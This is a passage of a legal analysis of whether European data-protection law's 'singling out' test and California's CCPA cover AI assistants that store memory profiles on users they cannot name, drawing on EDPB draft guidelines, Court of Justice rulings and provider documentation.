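# Singling out without identification: should data-protection law's test govern AI systems that profile users they cannot name?

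## How an AI assistant can profile a user it cannot name

In European data-protection law, singling out means distinguishing one person from all others in a given context. A company can do this without knowing who the person is. For example, it can use a number in a browser cookie to recognise a returning visitor and show them something different from what everyone else sees. Lawyers have argued for years about this practice in online advertising. The argument now extends to AI assistants, because the larger ones store notes about their users from one conversation to the next, and some of them can be used without an account.

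In a hypothetical case, a user opens an AI assistant in a web browser and never signs in. The provider has no name, email address or payment card for this person, but on the first visit its server placed a token, shortened here to 7f3a, in the browser, which sends it back with every message. The provider's database stores three notes alongside the token: the user is in debt, writes at night, and is probably pregnant. Most parts of this case already exist, but it goes one step beyond what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described in the product documentation current in autumn 2026. It is an open question whether the law should protect this user simply because the provider can tell them apart from other users.

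### From a conversation to a stored note

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It computes each reply from the prompt, which is the text it receives. An assistant that appears to remember its user relies on software that saves information from earlier conversations and adds it to the prompt.

The filing begins with extraction, in which software, often a second language model, goes through a chat and writes short statements about the user. The notes on 7f3a could come from different kinds of material. The user may have typed that a credit card was over its limit. The hour could come from the server, which records the time of each message. The pregnancy could be a guess from questions about nausea and safe painkillers, and the user may never have used the word. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company predicts whether an account belongs to a minor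 partly from similar traces, namely typical times of use and the general topics a person discusses.

Some inferences are much more personal than an age bracket. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin on the memory feature of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Parakhin recalls that the team first meant to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles from users after people objected to entries the system had inferred, such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". This is one person's recollection of one product, but it comes from someone who helped to ship the feature.

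OpenAI has changed both the timing and the scope of extraction. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory wrote notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that compiles notes from many past chats without being asked. The 2026 version builds on that process and revises old notes as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a trip the user took. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that its assistant Claude would add short topic files to memory during a chat, where it had previously summarised conversations after they ended.

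The system stores each note under a key, here 7f3a. The key is an identifier, meaning any value that lets a system recognise the same person or device again, such as a name, an account number, a cookie, or a fingerprint computed from device settings. A keyed profile is one that the provider finds again through an identifier. The notes in it don't need to contain the user's name. For example, one of OpenAI's sample notes for its Atlas web browser records only that "the user" regularly browses two sites for specialty tea.

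On the next visit, the server looks up the token, selects the notes relevant to the new message and inserts them into the prompt. It can select them by search. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude uses retrieval-augmented generation for past chats, meaning that software searches a store of text and passes the matching pieces to the model. So when user 7f3a asks for cheap dinner ideas, the model receives the question and the notes about debt and pregnancy. It may suggest lentils and leave out soft cheese without giving a reason.

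Memory can change an assistant's answer considerably. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure on "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the model gives a general checklist, but with memory it names the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a particular trigger.

A browser token is an imperfect key because it picks out a browser, and people share browsers. If the user's partner borrows the laptop, the assistant suggests dinners for a pregnant person, and the partner might learn of the pregnancy that way. If the user clears the cookies, the provider no longer recognizes the browser and starts a second profile. An account number is more stable, though family members share accounts too.

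### What the leading assistants keep

When a user signs in, an assistant can attach a profile to the account. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources for ChatGPT's memory. Users can open a summary of what the system holds, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying questions and answers, Google generates "personalised insights" from the chats in a user's Gemini activity record, which it deletes after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. Microsoft describes a similar function in Copilot that covers communication style, favourite topics, goals and recurring tasks.

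Companies differ on whether an assistant's memory can include a note like "probably pregnant". OpenAI states that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and Google states that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise its replies. Anthropic keeps health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of Claude's memory unless the user switches them on, and it never stores government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Anthropic does not list debt among the sensitive subjects. Claude's memory is on by default in the Free, Pro and Max plans, so it might well record the debt but not the pregnancy of a signed-in user in the same situation.

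A note can also outlast the chat that produced it. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the memory created from it.

OpenAI's documentation suggests that signed-out use of ChatGPT provides much less material for a profile. According to *The ChatGPT home page*, signed-out users can have only one conversation at a time, which they can access only during the current session on the same browser. The browser remains recognisable for longer. OpenAI's *Cookie policy* lists a chatgpt.com cookie called "oai-did", which lasts two years and which OpenAI classes as necessary for the service. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) mentions cookies that maintain preferences across sessions for people who are not logged in, and according to *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a signed-out user's choice about model training is also stored in the browser. OpenAI's cookie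 list does not connect "oai-did" with memory. But OpenAI has both a long-lived token and a system for writing notes, and joining them would depend more on a product decision than on new technology.

Google comes closer to the 7f3a case. Its general privacy policy says that when people are not signed in, Google stores information about them with unique identifiers tied to the browser, application or device, which lets it show them more relevant search results or ads based on their activity. This is a keyed profile that lacks only the written notes. Google has not said that Gemini keeps such notes on signed-out users; its description of Memory concerns chats saved in an activity record. In the same passage of the policy, Google says it treats information stored with an account as personal information, but it makes no matching statement about the signed-out identifiers. This proves little about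 Google's legal position in Europe, but the distinction between information stored with and without an account is very close to the one in dispute.

Temporary chats vary in how much existing information about the user they draw on and how long they are kept. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user picks the "Unpersonalized" setting before the first message. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Google stores temporary Gemini chats with the user's account for 72 hours. Claude's incognito chats neither use nor add to memory, but Claude can still access the custom styles and preferences in the user's profile. Anthropic keeps these chats for 30 days by default, according to *Use incognito chats*. All three companies can therefore have a transcript after the conversation ends,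 even where they keep no profile.

### Five designs

An assistant can store what it has worked out about a user in several places and retrieve it in more than one way. Five designs cover most of the possibilities.

In the case of 7f3a, and in every signed-in memory feature described above, the provider stores a keyed profile. It holds both the notes and the value used to look them up, so it can read, correct or delete the profile, or use it to target advertising, whenever it likes.

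The same notes could instead be stored only on the user's device. The browser or phone would select the relevant ones and send them with each message, and the provider would use them to write the reply and then discard them. In a stricter version, the model would run on the device and nothing would leave it. In both versions, the provider would keep no file on anyone, but the dinner ideas would be as personal as before.

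A writing-style vector could let the system recognize a returning user without a token. The vector is a list of numbers, perhaps several hundred, that a model computes from a passage of text. A suitably trained model gives more similar lists for passages by the same author than for passages by different authors. The provider would store one list with each user's notes. Once an unknown visitor has typed a few paragraphs, the system would compute a new list, find the nearest stored one and, if the two were close enough, load the notes. Clearing cookies would not help 7f3a avoid this, since people keep their habits of spelling and punctuation when they switch browsers. The errors would also differ from those of a token, because two strangers who write alike could receive each other's notes.

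A developer can also train a model on chats stripped of names. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the output comes closer to the training text. 7f3a's messages leave at most a faint effect spread over the whole model, or in some cases a passage that the model can reproduce. This design has no database row for 7f3a and involves no lookup.

Current practice already partly resembles this design. OpenAI trains on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns the setting off, and its European policy refers to content that it has "de-identified and disassociated from your account". Google disconnects chats from the account before it sends them to outside reviewers, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Deleting the activity record does not delete those copies because, Google says, they are no longer connected to the account.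 Cutting the link hides the user from the reviewer but also leaves the user with no way to reach the data.

The last type is the in-session profile, which a model infers about its user during one conversation and does not keep. By the tenth message, the model may be answering user 7f3a as someone who is short of money and expecting a child, without using any note, token or vector. The temporary chats on the market only approximate this, because providers retain the transcripts and anyone who holds a transcript can make a profile from it.

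### The legal terms and the dispute

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The provider keeps notes on 7f3a for its own service, so it would be a controller if those notes are personal data.

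The GDPR covers pseudonymous data, which can be tied to a particular person only with additional information that is kept separately, such as a table matching codes to names. It does not cover anonymous data, which do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a piece of data points to someone can depend on what it is stored with. As a safeguard, Google coarsens location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before storing it with a Gemini chat. Such an area does not point to anyone on its own, but it adds to a person's profile when it is stored under their account number.

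The notes on 7f3a do not fit neatly into either category. There may be no separate table that matches the token to a name, and so no additional information to draw on. But the notes plainly concern one person, and the provider acts on them each time that person returns. The user could also reveal their name at any time, for example by pasting in a CV.

In many commercial products, one company knows the user's name and another runs the AI model. Suppose a budgeting app knows its customer's full name and runs its chat feature on an outside provider's model. With each message the app sends the code C-2041 instead of the name. The chats are personal data for the app, since it holds the table matching codes to names. Whether they are personal data for the model provider depends on its role, at least under draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the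 national data-protection authorities. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted for consultation on 7 July 2026, accept that the same information can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. But a company that processes data on behalf of a controller must look at the data from the controller's perspective. In the EDPB's example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis, and the records are personal data for both. If a research institute sets its own purposes and receives hospital data that do not by themselves identify patients, the EDPB would judge the data from the institute's own perspective.

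OpenAI's terms suggest the agency model. Its European policy does not cover content that it processes for customers of its programming interface (API), which falls under the customer agreements instead, and by default OpenAI does not train on API inputs and outputs. A provider that used the budgeting app's chats for its own purposes would be closer to the research institute's position, and might then argue that it could never identify C-2041.

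There are three positions on how the law should treat a user like 7f3a. The first is that data-protection law should apply whenever a system can distinguish one person from others. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2016), in *Singling out people without knowing their names*, defended this position against advertising companies that claimed to process no personal data as long as they attached no names. He replied that a name is only one of several identifiers, and not the most practical one for targeting. The second position is that the GDPR should cover the assistant's notes only if the provider, or someone it could plausibly turn to, has a realistic means of finding out who the user is. The third is that the law should instead regulate harms or practices, such as exploiting a user's debt or pregnancy, whether or not the token counts as personal data.

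## What singling out means in European law

Some lawyers would protect user 7f3a simply for being distinguishable, while others would first require a realistic way to find the user's name. Both groups rely on Article 4(1) of the GDPR, which defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" but does not define "identify". A natural person is a human rather than a company, and can be identifiable "directly or indirectly", through an identifier such as a name, an identification number, location data or "an online identifier", or through factors specific to the person's physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity.

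The term "singling out" comes from Recital 26 of the GDPR, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles. Anyone deciding whether a person is identifiable must consider every means that the controller or someone else would be reasonably likely to use to identify that person. The recital gives one example of such means, in the words "such as singling out".

On a narrow reading of those words, singling out is only a step towards identification. The recital refers to means used to identify a person, so a company that has singled someone out must still have something to learn, presumably who the person is. On a wide reading, singling someone out is itself a way of identifying them, just as handing over cash is a way of paying in a shop that accepts "means of payment, such as cash". The choice of reading could decide the case of 7f3a, since the token singles the user out on every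 visit. That is enough to make the notes personal data on the wide reading, but on the narrow one they are personal data only if the provider also has a realistic way to find out who is typing.

Neighbouring provisions support both readings. Article 4(1) lists online identifiers alongside names, which favours the wide reading. But Recital 30 says that traces from IP addresses and cookies can be used to "create profiles of the natural persons and identify them", which suggests that profiling and identifying are different things. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, had a similar recital on identifiability without the words "such as singling out". The legislators presumably added them for a reason, but it would be unusual to settle such a large question through an example in a recital.

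Lawyers often confuse this question with the question of whose means of identifying a person count. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes an absolute approach, under which data are personal for everyone if any third party could re-identify the person, however unlikely that is. The relative approach considers what a particular holder can realistically do. Either approach is compatible with either reading of "singling out". A lawyer can believe that only the holder's own means matter and that recognising a returning browser is enough to count as identification in law. Most of the case law concerns whose means count, and much of the argument about unnamed users arises because people read those cases as deciding what identification is.

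### The regulators' opinions of 2007 and 2014

Regulators used the phrase before it entered the law. In a 2007 opinion on the concept of personal data, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, considered a person identified when someone distinguishes them from all other members of a group. A name is not always necessary, it said, because other identifiers can single a person out. The Working Party was thinking of the web, where tracking tools follow the behaviour of a machine and, through it, its user. A company can then sort the user by socio-economic or psychological criteria and make decisions about them without asking for a name, because the computer already serves as a point of contact. 7f3a is in the same situation, apart from the chat window.

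Under the same opinion, however, a purely hypothetical possibility of singling someone out was not enough to make that person identifiable. The Working Party also accepted that coded research data could be personal for the holder of the key but not necessarily for other holders, if the research scheme ruled out re-identification and technical measures guarded against it. In 2007, then, the regulators defined identification broadly but accepted that whether someone was identifiable could depend on the means available to whoever held the data.

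In 2014 the Working Party shifted both parts of its position in an opinion on anonymisation techniques. The opinion listed three risks that good anonymisation should remove: singling out, linking records about the same person, and inferring new facts about someone. Singling out, which in 2007 had described something a company does to a person, now meant the possibility of isolating one individual's records in a dataset. The Working Party also moved towards the absolute approach. It considered a file of individual journeys with the names removed to be personal data for anyone who received it, if the company that removed them kept the original.

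### What the Court of Justice has decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the GDPR means, and the Working Party's opinions never bound it. The Court has not yet ruled on a company that recognises people it cannot name, but five of its judgments address closely related questions.

In *Breyer* (2016), Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the German state because federal websites stored their visitors' dynamic IP addresses, which internet providers reassign from time to time. The websites knew the address and the time of the visit, but only the internet provider could match them to a subscriber. The Court held that such an address was not information about an *identified* person, since it did not directly reveal who owned the computer. The visitor could still be *identifiable*, however, because German law gave website operators legal channels, for instance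 after a cyberattack, through which the authorities could obtain the subscriber's details. The Court would have decided otherwise if the law had prohibited identification, or if identification had required so much time, cost and labour that the risk was insignificant.

*Breyer* is good evidence for the narrow reading, because the judges asked whether the address could be linked to a person's identity. It is weaker evidence about browser tokens, because a changing address is a poor way to recognise a returning visitor and the German websites were not using it to build profiles. The Court also applied the 1995 directive, whose recital did not mention singling out.

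In *Scania* (2023), a German association of vehicle-parts dealers wanted the truck maker Scania to provide vehicle identification numbers with its repair information, and the Court had to decide whether the numbers were personal data. By itself such a number describes a truck, but it becomes personal data for a dealer who can reasonably link it to an owner, for example through a registration certificate that shows both. It then also becomes personal data, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplies it, even if the manufacturer could not make the link alone.

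The Court decided two more cases on 7 March 2024. In *OC v Commission*, the EU's anti-fraud office had published a press release about a scientist it accused of misusing a research grant. The release did not name the scientist but gave their gender and nationality, their father's occupation, the size of the grant and the location of the host institution. The General Court, the EU's lower court, had found that these details did not make the scientist identifiable. The Court of Justice disagreed, because readers could combine them with other information by reasonable means. As the EDPB notes in its draft guidelines, the release was meant for journalists, including investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average person. In this case, too, identification meant finding out who someone was.

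*IAB Europe* concerned a system for recording a user's consent choices in a string of characters, which websites and advertising companies then share. IAB Europe, an online advertising industry association, had designed the system. The Court held that the string was personal data where someone could, by reasonable means, associate it with an identifier such as the IP address of the user's device, because the combination made it possible to build a profile of the user and identify them. IAB Europe could not combine the two itself, but its rules entitled it to demand the necessary information from its members. The Court did not explain how the IP address could lead to a name. *IAB Europe* is therefore the judgment that best supports the wide reading, but it is not decisive, because *Breyer* had already shown how an IP address can lead to a subscriber.

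The fifth case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had wound up the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited shareholders and creditors to comment. It gave each comment a random 33-digit code, sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, and kept the information linking the codes to people. Some participants complained because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. The case fell under a separate regulation for those institutions, but that regulation's recital on identifiability also gives singling out as an example of a means of identifying someone.

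The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if the SRB's safeguards prevented Deloitte from tracing them to the participants, including by cross-checking against other sources. But the SRB still had to name Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB could identify the participants at that point.

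Campaigners and their critics disagree about how broadly the judgment applies. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, in the newsletter digidata, reports that the Austrian privacy group noyb stressed the specific facts of the case and saw "very little room" to exempt pseudonyms from the GDPR. The article calls this reading selective because it keeps the part of the judgment about the SRB's duties and plays down the part about Deloitte. The article's reading is stronger on whose means of identification count, since the Court stated the relative approach in general terms.

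The judgment gives only indirect guidance on what counts as identification. Deloitte could tell every comment from every other by its code, and the Court still accepted that the authors might be unidentifiable to it. So being able to tell comments apart can't be enough. But Deloitte was assessing arguments about the value of a bank. It had no way to reach any author, and its codes labelled comments rather than tracking people over time. The provider of 7f3a's assistant, by contrast, sees the same browser return and responds to it.

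### Identification in the 2026 draft guidelines

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation fill the gap the Court has left, and they largely adopt the wide reading. Under the EDPB's definition, to identify someone is to "distinguish them from others within a given context", which makes it possible to treat them differently. Either a direct identifier or a combination of attributes can do this. In one of the EDPB's examples, a street camera shows many people in black suits and many people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. That description identifies the person in the context of that street, even if whoever is watching the screen does not know who it is.

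Under the definition, the holder must be able to distinguish the person, and this must make different treatment possible. The holder need not have treated anyone differently yet, so a provider that stored a token and notes but had not switched on personalisation would probably still meet the definition.

Example 6 of the draft applies it to advertising. Several websites use the same advertising company. They send it only the pages each visitor has viewed and a pseudonym computed from a fingerprint of the visitor's device, without names, IP addresses or email addresses. The company uses the pseudonyms to connect visits across sites, profile the visitors and choose their adverts. According to the EDPB, the visitors are identified or identifiable for both the websites and the advertising company, because the company "can (and, indeed, does)" use the pseudonyms to distinguish them and treat them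 differently. The lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2026) conclude more generally that a person may already be identified if a company can persistently recognise them, profile them or single them out, even when their real-world identity remains unknown.

The case of 7f3a is easier than Example 6. The provider itself places the token and communicates directly with the user, and leaving soft cheese out of a reply is at least as clearly different treatment as choosing an advert. Example 6 also weakens the position of an outside model provider that knows the budgeting app's customer only as C-2041. Under the reasoning of Example 6, the provider could no longer rely on not knowing the customer's name once it built a profile around the code for its own purposes and adapted its answers to that profile.

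The EDPB also explains that the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" concerns only possible future identification, and that information about someone who has already been identified is not anonymous. If distinguishing a user from others counts as identifying them, the provider identified user 7f3a on the second visit. It could not then defend itself by showing how difficult or expensive it would be to discover the user's name.

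Paragraph 50 of the draft lists simple cases in which data are obviously not anonymous. They include files with names or phone numbers, and a dataset that someone clearly uses for "evaluating, treating or influencing the status or behaviour of a specific individual". An assistant's memory exists to shape how the assistant treats one user, so on its face the second case covers the notes on 7f3a.

However, the Board took that wording from a different part of the test. Data are personal only if they relate to a person and that person is identified or identifiable. One of the traditional ways to show that data *relate* to a person is to show that they are used to evaluate or influence that person, and paragraph 16 of the draft uses nearly the same words for that purpose. In paragraph 50, the phrase helps to decide whether the data are anonymous. This step is defensible if a company can influence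 a specific individual only after distinguishing that individual, but the Board assumes the wide reading rather than arguing for it. In *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, the legal scholar Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) complains more generally that people too often confuse the two halves of the test.

The Board's definition also has little support in case law, and the paragraph that contains it cites no judgment. The draft lists an IP address alongside a name as a single piece of data that can identify someone, but in *Breyer* the Court found that a dynamic IP address did not by itself relate to an identified person. The law firm McCann FitzGerald remarks in *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* that not all of the Board's more noteworthy views are based on case law. National authorities will probably follow the guidelines, but a court could reject them.

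At an event the Board held in December 2025, some participants asked it to reconsider the singling-out criterion, while others insisted that online identifiers are personal data because they allow companies to act on individuals, as in targeted advertising (EDPB, 2026). The Board adopted the second position in its July draft.

The consultation on the Board's anonymisation draft closed on 30 October 2026, and the Board had announced no final version by late November. Its pace on other subjects suggests a long wait. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on using personal data for a "legitimate interest", took 25 months to go from the consultation draft to the final text of 10 November 2026. Sidley expects much of the anonymisation draft to survive, as drafts by the Board usually do. The European Commission's proposal to amend the definition of personal data could still change the law on which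 the draft is based.

### Why a unique record is not enough

Most of the draft is about a different situation, in which an organisation wants to remove personal data from a dataset so that it can use or share the dataset freely. The Board revised the three risks from 2014 for this situation and turned them into criteria.

A dataset meets the criterion of No Record Isolation if it contains no combination of values that belongs to only one person. PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing, describes the Board's example of five patient records with sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis. Each combination occurs only once, so the dataset fails. Datasets with more attributes per person fail more easily, because two people are less likely to share every value.

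No Linkage concerns whether someone could link a record to one in another dataset that relates, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same individual, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In the EDPB's example, a board-game shop deletes its customers' names but keeps their purchases. Someone could match these with a public website where people list the games they own.

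Under No Inference, nobody should be able to draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about one person from the data. The EDPB imagines a company that pays its six engineers €550,000 in total. A second report shows that the five engineers in one team cost €480,000, so anyone with both documents knows that the sixth earns €70,000. By contrast, a bank might learn from anonymised old loans that people with certain attributes often default, and then apply this to a new customer. The conclusion about the customer is personal data, but the old loan data remain anonymous, because the customer was never in them and the bank has only used a general pattern. (Language models raise harder versions of this problem.)

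Data that meet all three criteria can safely count as anonymous. digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* calls the criteria "warning lights, not a guillotine", because an organisation whose dataset fails one of them has to analyse it further and may still find that the data are anonymous.

The Board's clearest illustration, which PPC Land summarises, is a cinema survey in which each respondent answers thirty questions in free text. With so many answers, almost every response is unique, so the survey fails No Record Isolation. But nothing in it ties a set of answers to an identifiable person. The cinema can tell that one person wrote everything in row 212, but it cannot find that person in the foyer or send them a different offer, so the survey can still count as anonymous.

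This is why it matters that the 2014 criterion "No Singling Out" is now called isolation, a change McCann FitzGerald notes. The Board treats isolation as a property of a table and uses "singling out" for what someone can do to a person with that table, which is closer to how the Working Party used the term in 2007. Altman (2021) had already described isolation as an incomplete theory of singling out. One reason it is incomplete is that isolation can happen by chance. In a random group of 365 people, the description "born on 1 January" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time, so someone can isolate a person without having seen any data.

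The notes on 7f3a differ from the cinema survey, which has uniqueness without contact. Thousands of users might share the combination of being in debt, writing at night and probably being pregnant, so without the token the record could well pass the isolation test. The token makes the record unique and also reconnects the notes with the person on the next visit.

If the provider deleted every token and kept only the notes, perhaps to study how people use the assistant, the file would look more like the survey, and the test of reasonably likely means would matter. Under the EDPB's demanding standard, the likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in reality. An organisation should not rely on its lack of interest in identifying anyone, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. A contractual promise not to re-identify people can support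 technical measures but carries less weight than a legal prohibition. The Board also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper. Thirty remarks about films reveal little about who wrote them, but a year of notes from an assistant might mention an employer, a diagnosis and a street.

Identification need not be certain either. A technique counts if its result is accurate and reliable enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently. In one example, an analyst infers salaries from a staff dataset, but only one inference is correct and the analyst cannot tell which. The Board does not regard this as identification. The token on the shared laptop is also imperfect, since it sometimes leads to the partner instead of the user, but the provider's use of it probably still counts as identification. The draft accepts a device's hardware identifier as a way to identify the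 person who uses the device, and a token that usually leads to the right person is much more reliable than the analyst's guess.

### The French and British courts after SRB

Two national courts dealt with these questions in February 2026, and Stalla-Bourdillon has analysed both decisions. The French case concerned GERS, a company that sells health statistics. One of its databases covered 13.4 million medical consultations under 4 million patient codes. Another held about 78 million customer identifiers from 8,500 pharmacies. Although GERS did not have the patients' or customers' names, the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, treated the data as personal and fined GERS and other companies in its group. The companies appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

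The Conseil d'État upheld the CNIL's view and declined to refer questions to the Court of Justice. The records contained age, sex, illnesses and medicines, the dates and sometimes the exact times of visits, and details that could be used to trace the doctor or pharmacy. The CNIL had shown that someone with ordinary spreadsheet software could reconstruct a patient's path through the health system, and that the risk of re-identification was especially high for rare treatments. It did not matter that nobody had identified a patient.

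Under a simple version of the wide reading, the patient codes alone would have decided the case, because each code distinguishes one patient from the others. The court also examined how easily someone could connect the records to real people. Stalla-Bourdillon considers this concrete assessment a necessary second step whenever a risk of singling out, linkage or inference remains. The court's approach also fits the EDPB's draft. GERS produced statistics and did not need to reach individual patients, so its databases resembled the cinema survey more than an advertising profile. The result differed from the survey's because medical histories are much easier to trace. The decision therefore leaves open how the court would assess a company that recognises and treats people individually without any prospect of naming them.

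Stalla-Bourdillon clearly worries about that case. In the earlier article *Between nuance and caution*, Stalla-Bourdillon warned courts and regulators against a formalistic definition of personal data that plays down the impact of singling out.

In the British case, attackers collected payment-card details over about nine months in 2017 and 2018 from the systems of DSG Retail, which owned several large shop chains. The attack affected more than 5.6 million cards. The attackers obtained the cardholder's name in about 8,000 cases, but for most cards they had only the number and the expiry date. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection authority, fined DSG £500,000 for poor security, and a tribunal later halved the fine. DSG argued that it had no duty to protect the bare card details from the attackers, because the attackers could not tell whose cards they were and so did not acquire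 personal data.

The Upper Tribunal accepted this argument, but the Court of Appeal rejected it. It held that a company must protect data about people it can identify, even if a thief could not identify them. The court applied the UK's Data Protection Act 1998, which implemented the old EU directive, and its judgment does not bind courts in the EU. But it discussed *EDPS v SRB* with approval and reached a similar result. DSG's duty to keep data secure depended on what DSG itself knew, as the SRB's duty to inform had depended on the SRB's own knowledge.

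The court did not need to decide whether the card details were personal data in the thieves' hands. On the EDPB's definition they might well be, since someone with a working card number can take money from one particular person without knowing that person's name. The court also did not have to consider a company like 7f3a's provider, because DSG could identify its customers in the ordinary sense and so clearly held personal data. If thieves copied the notes on 7f3a, the provider could not excuse weak security on the ground that the thieves didn't know who the user was, but it could still argue that it had never known either.

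## How California's law covers people without names

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which the legislature passed in 2018 and voters strengthened in 2020, protects information that someone could link to a particular person. Its definitions do not use the phrase "singling out", but they allow a cookie to take the place of the person's name. If user 7f3a lives in California, the Act almost certainly covers the notes about debt, late-night writing and pregnancy.

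These definitions are in section 1798.140 of the state's Civil Code. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) reprints the section. The bill, which stalled in committee in August 2026, would have changed only the exemption for publicly available information.

### From a cookie to a consumer

Personal information includes anything that identifies, relates to or describes a consumer, or that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a particular consumer or household". Information has to meet only one of these criteria, so it can qualify without identifying anyone.

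The Act defines a consumer as a California resident, "however identified, including by any unique identifier". A unique identifier is a persistent value that a company can use to recognise a person, a family or a linked device "over time and across different services". The Act's examples include cookies, IP addresses, customer numbers and unique pseudonyms. The token 7f3a is such a cookie, so the notes filed under it are linked to a particular consumer, whether or not the company knows that consumer's name.

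The phrase "across different services" is probably not a strict condition, because the legislature listed customer numbers, which usually work at only one company. The provider's token could therefore qualify although it works on only one website. Even if a court treated the phrase as a strict condition, the Act separately lists online identifiers and "other similar identifiers" as personal information, and the notes would still describe the user.

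The Act also covers probabilistic identifiers, which identify a consumer or device "to a degree of certainty of more probable than not". A device fingerprint would meet this standard if it found the right device 60% of the time, but not if it did so 40% of the time. A writing-style vector might also qualify if most of its matches were correct. However, the identification must be based on the categories of personal information in the Act or on similar ones, and it is less clear that writing style is similar enough. The EDPB's draft guidelines have no such threshold, and under them a result need only be accurate and reliable enough to distinguish someone.

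### Guesses about the user

The Act's list of personal information includes inferences that a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer", including the consumer's preferences, behaviour and predispositions. State assembly member Kevin Kiley asked the attorney general whether consumers have a right to see inferences that a business has generated itself. In *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022), Attorney General Rob Bonta and Deputy Attorney General Susan Duncan Lee concluded that they do. The opinion does not bind the courts, but it shows how one of the Act's two enforcers interprets the law.

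According to the opinion, an inference is personal information if the business drew it from a kind of information listed in the Act and uses it to create a profile. The underlying facts can come from the consumer, a data broker or a public register. The profile requirement excludes inferences that a business uses for something other than "predicting, targeting, or affecting consumer behavior". For example, a shop might work out a customer's nine-digit postcode to deliver a parcel and then delete it. The shop doesn't have to disclose the postcode if it doesn't use it to predict anything about the customer.

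The note "probably pregnant" meets both conditions. The provider inferred it from the user's messages and uses it to decide what to suggest. The opinion does not discuss consumers whom a business cannot name, but neither condition depends on a name. Bonta and Lee give pregnancy as an example of a sensitive inference that can be especially painful for a consumer when it is wrong or out of date.

Kiley's letter had suggested that a business does not "collect" what it generates itself. Bonta and Lee replied that the right covers information collected *about* a consumer, not only *from* one. They added that disclosure need not reveal trade secrets, because a business can keep its algorithm secret while disclosing its inferences about the person who asks. A business that claims an inference is itself a trade secret has to prove it, and a blanket claim is not enough.

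The Act gives the note about pregnancy more protection than the note about debt. Information that a business collects and analyses about a consumer's health is "sensitive", and the consumer can tell the business to limit its use. Financial information is sensitive only in narrow cases, such as an account number with its password.

### Removing the link

The Act does not apply to "deidentified" information, meaning information that cannot reasonably be used to infer anything about a particular consumer or be linked to one. This exemption holds only if the company that has the information takes reasonable measures to prevent anyone from associating it with a consumer or household, publicly commits to keeping it deidentified and not attempting to reidentify it, and binds every recipient to the same rules by contract. The company may attempt reidentification only to test its deidentification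 methods.

The notes on 7f3a cannot meet this definition while the provider keeps the token. If the provider deleted the tokens and kept the notes for research, it would first have to consider whether the details in them could still lead to someone, and then publish its commitment. California requires both the technical work and the public commitment, so a provider that did only one could not use the exemption. The EDPB's draft does not make such a commitment a general condition of anonymity.

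Replacing a name with a code does not take information outside the Act either. The Act defines pseudonymised information much as the GDPR does, but does not exempt it. It exempts aggregate information about groups of consumers if the information is not reasonably linkable to any consumer or household, "including via a device". This wording is good evidence that a link to someone's device can count as a link to that person.

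### Personal information inside AI systems

California's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (AB 1008), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2024, added a list of formats in which personal information can exist. The list includes paper documents, ordinary digital files and "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

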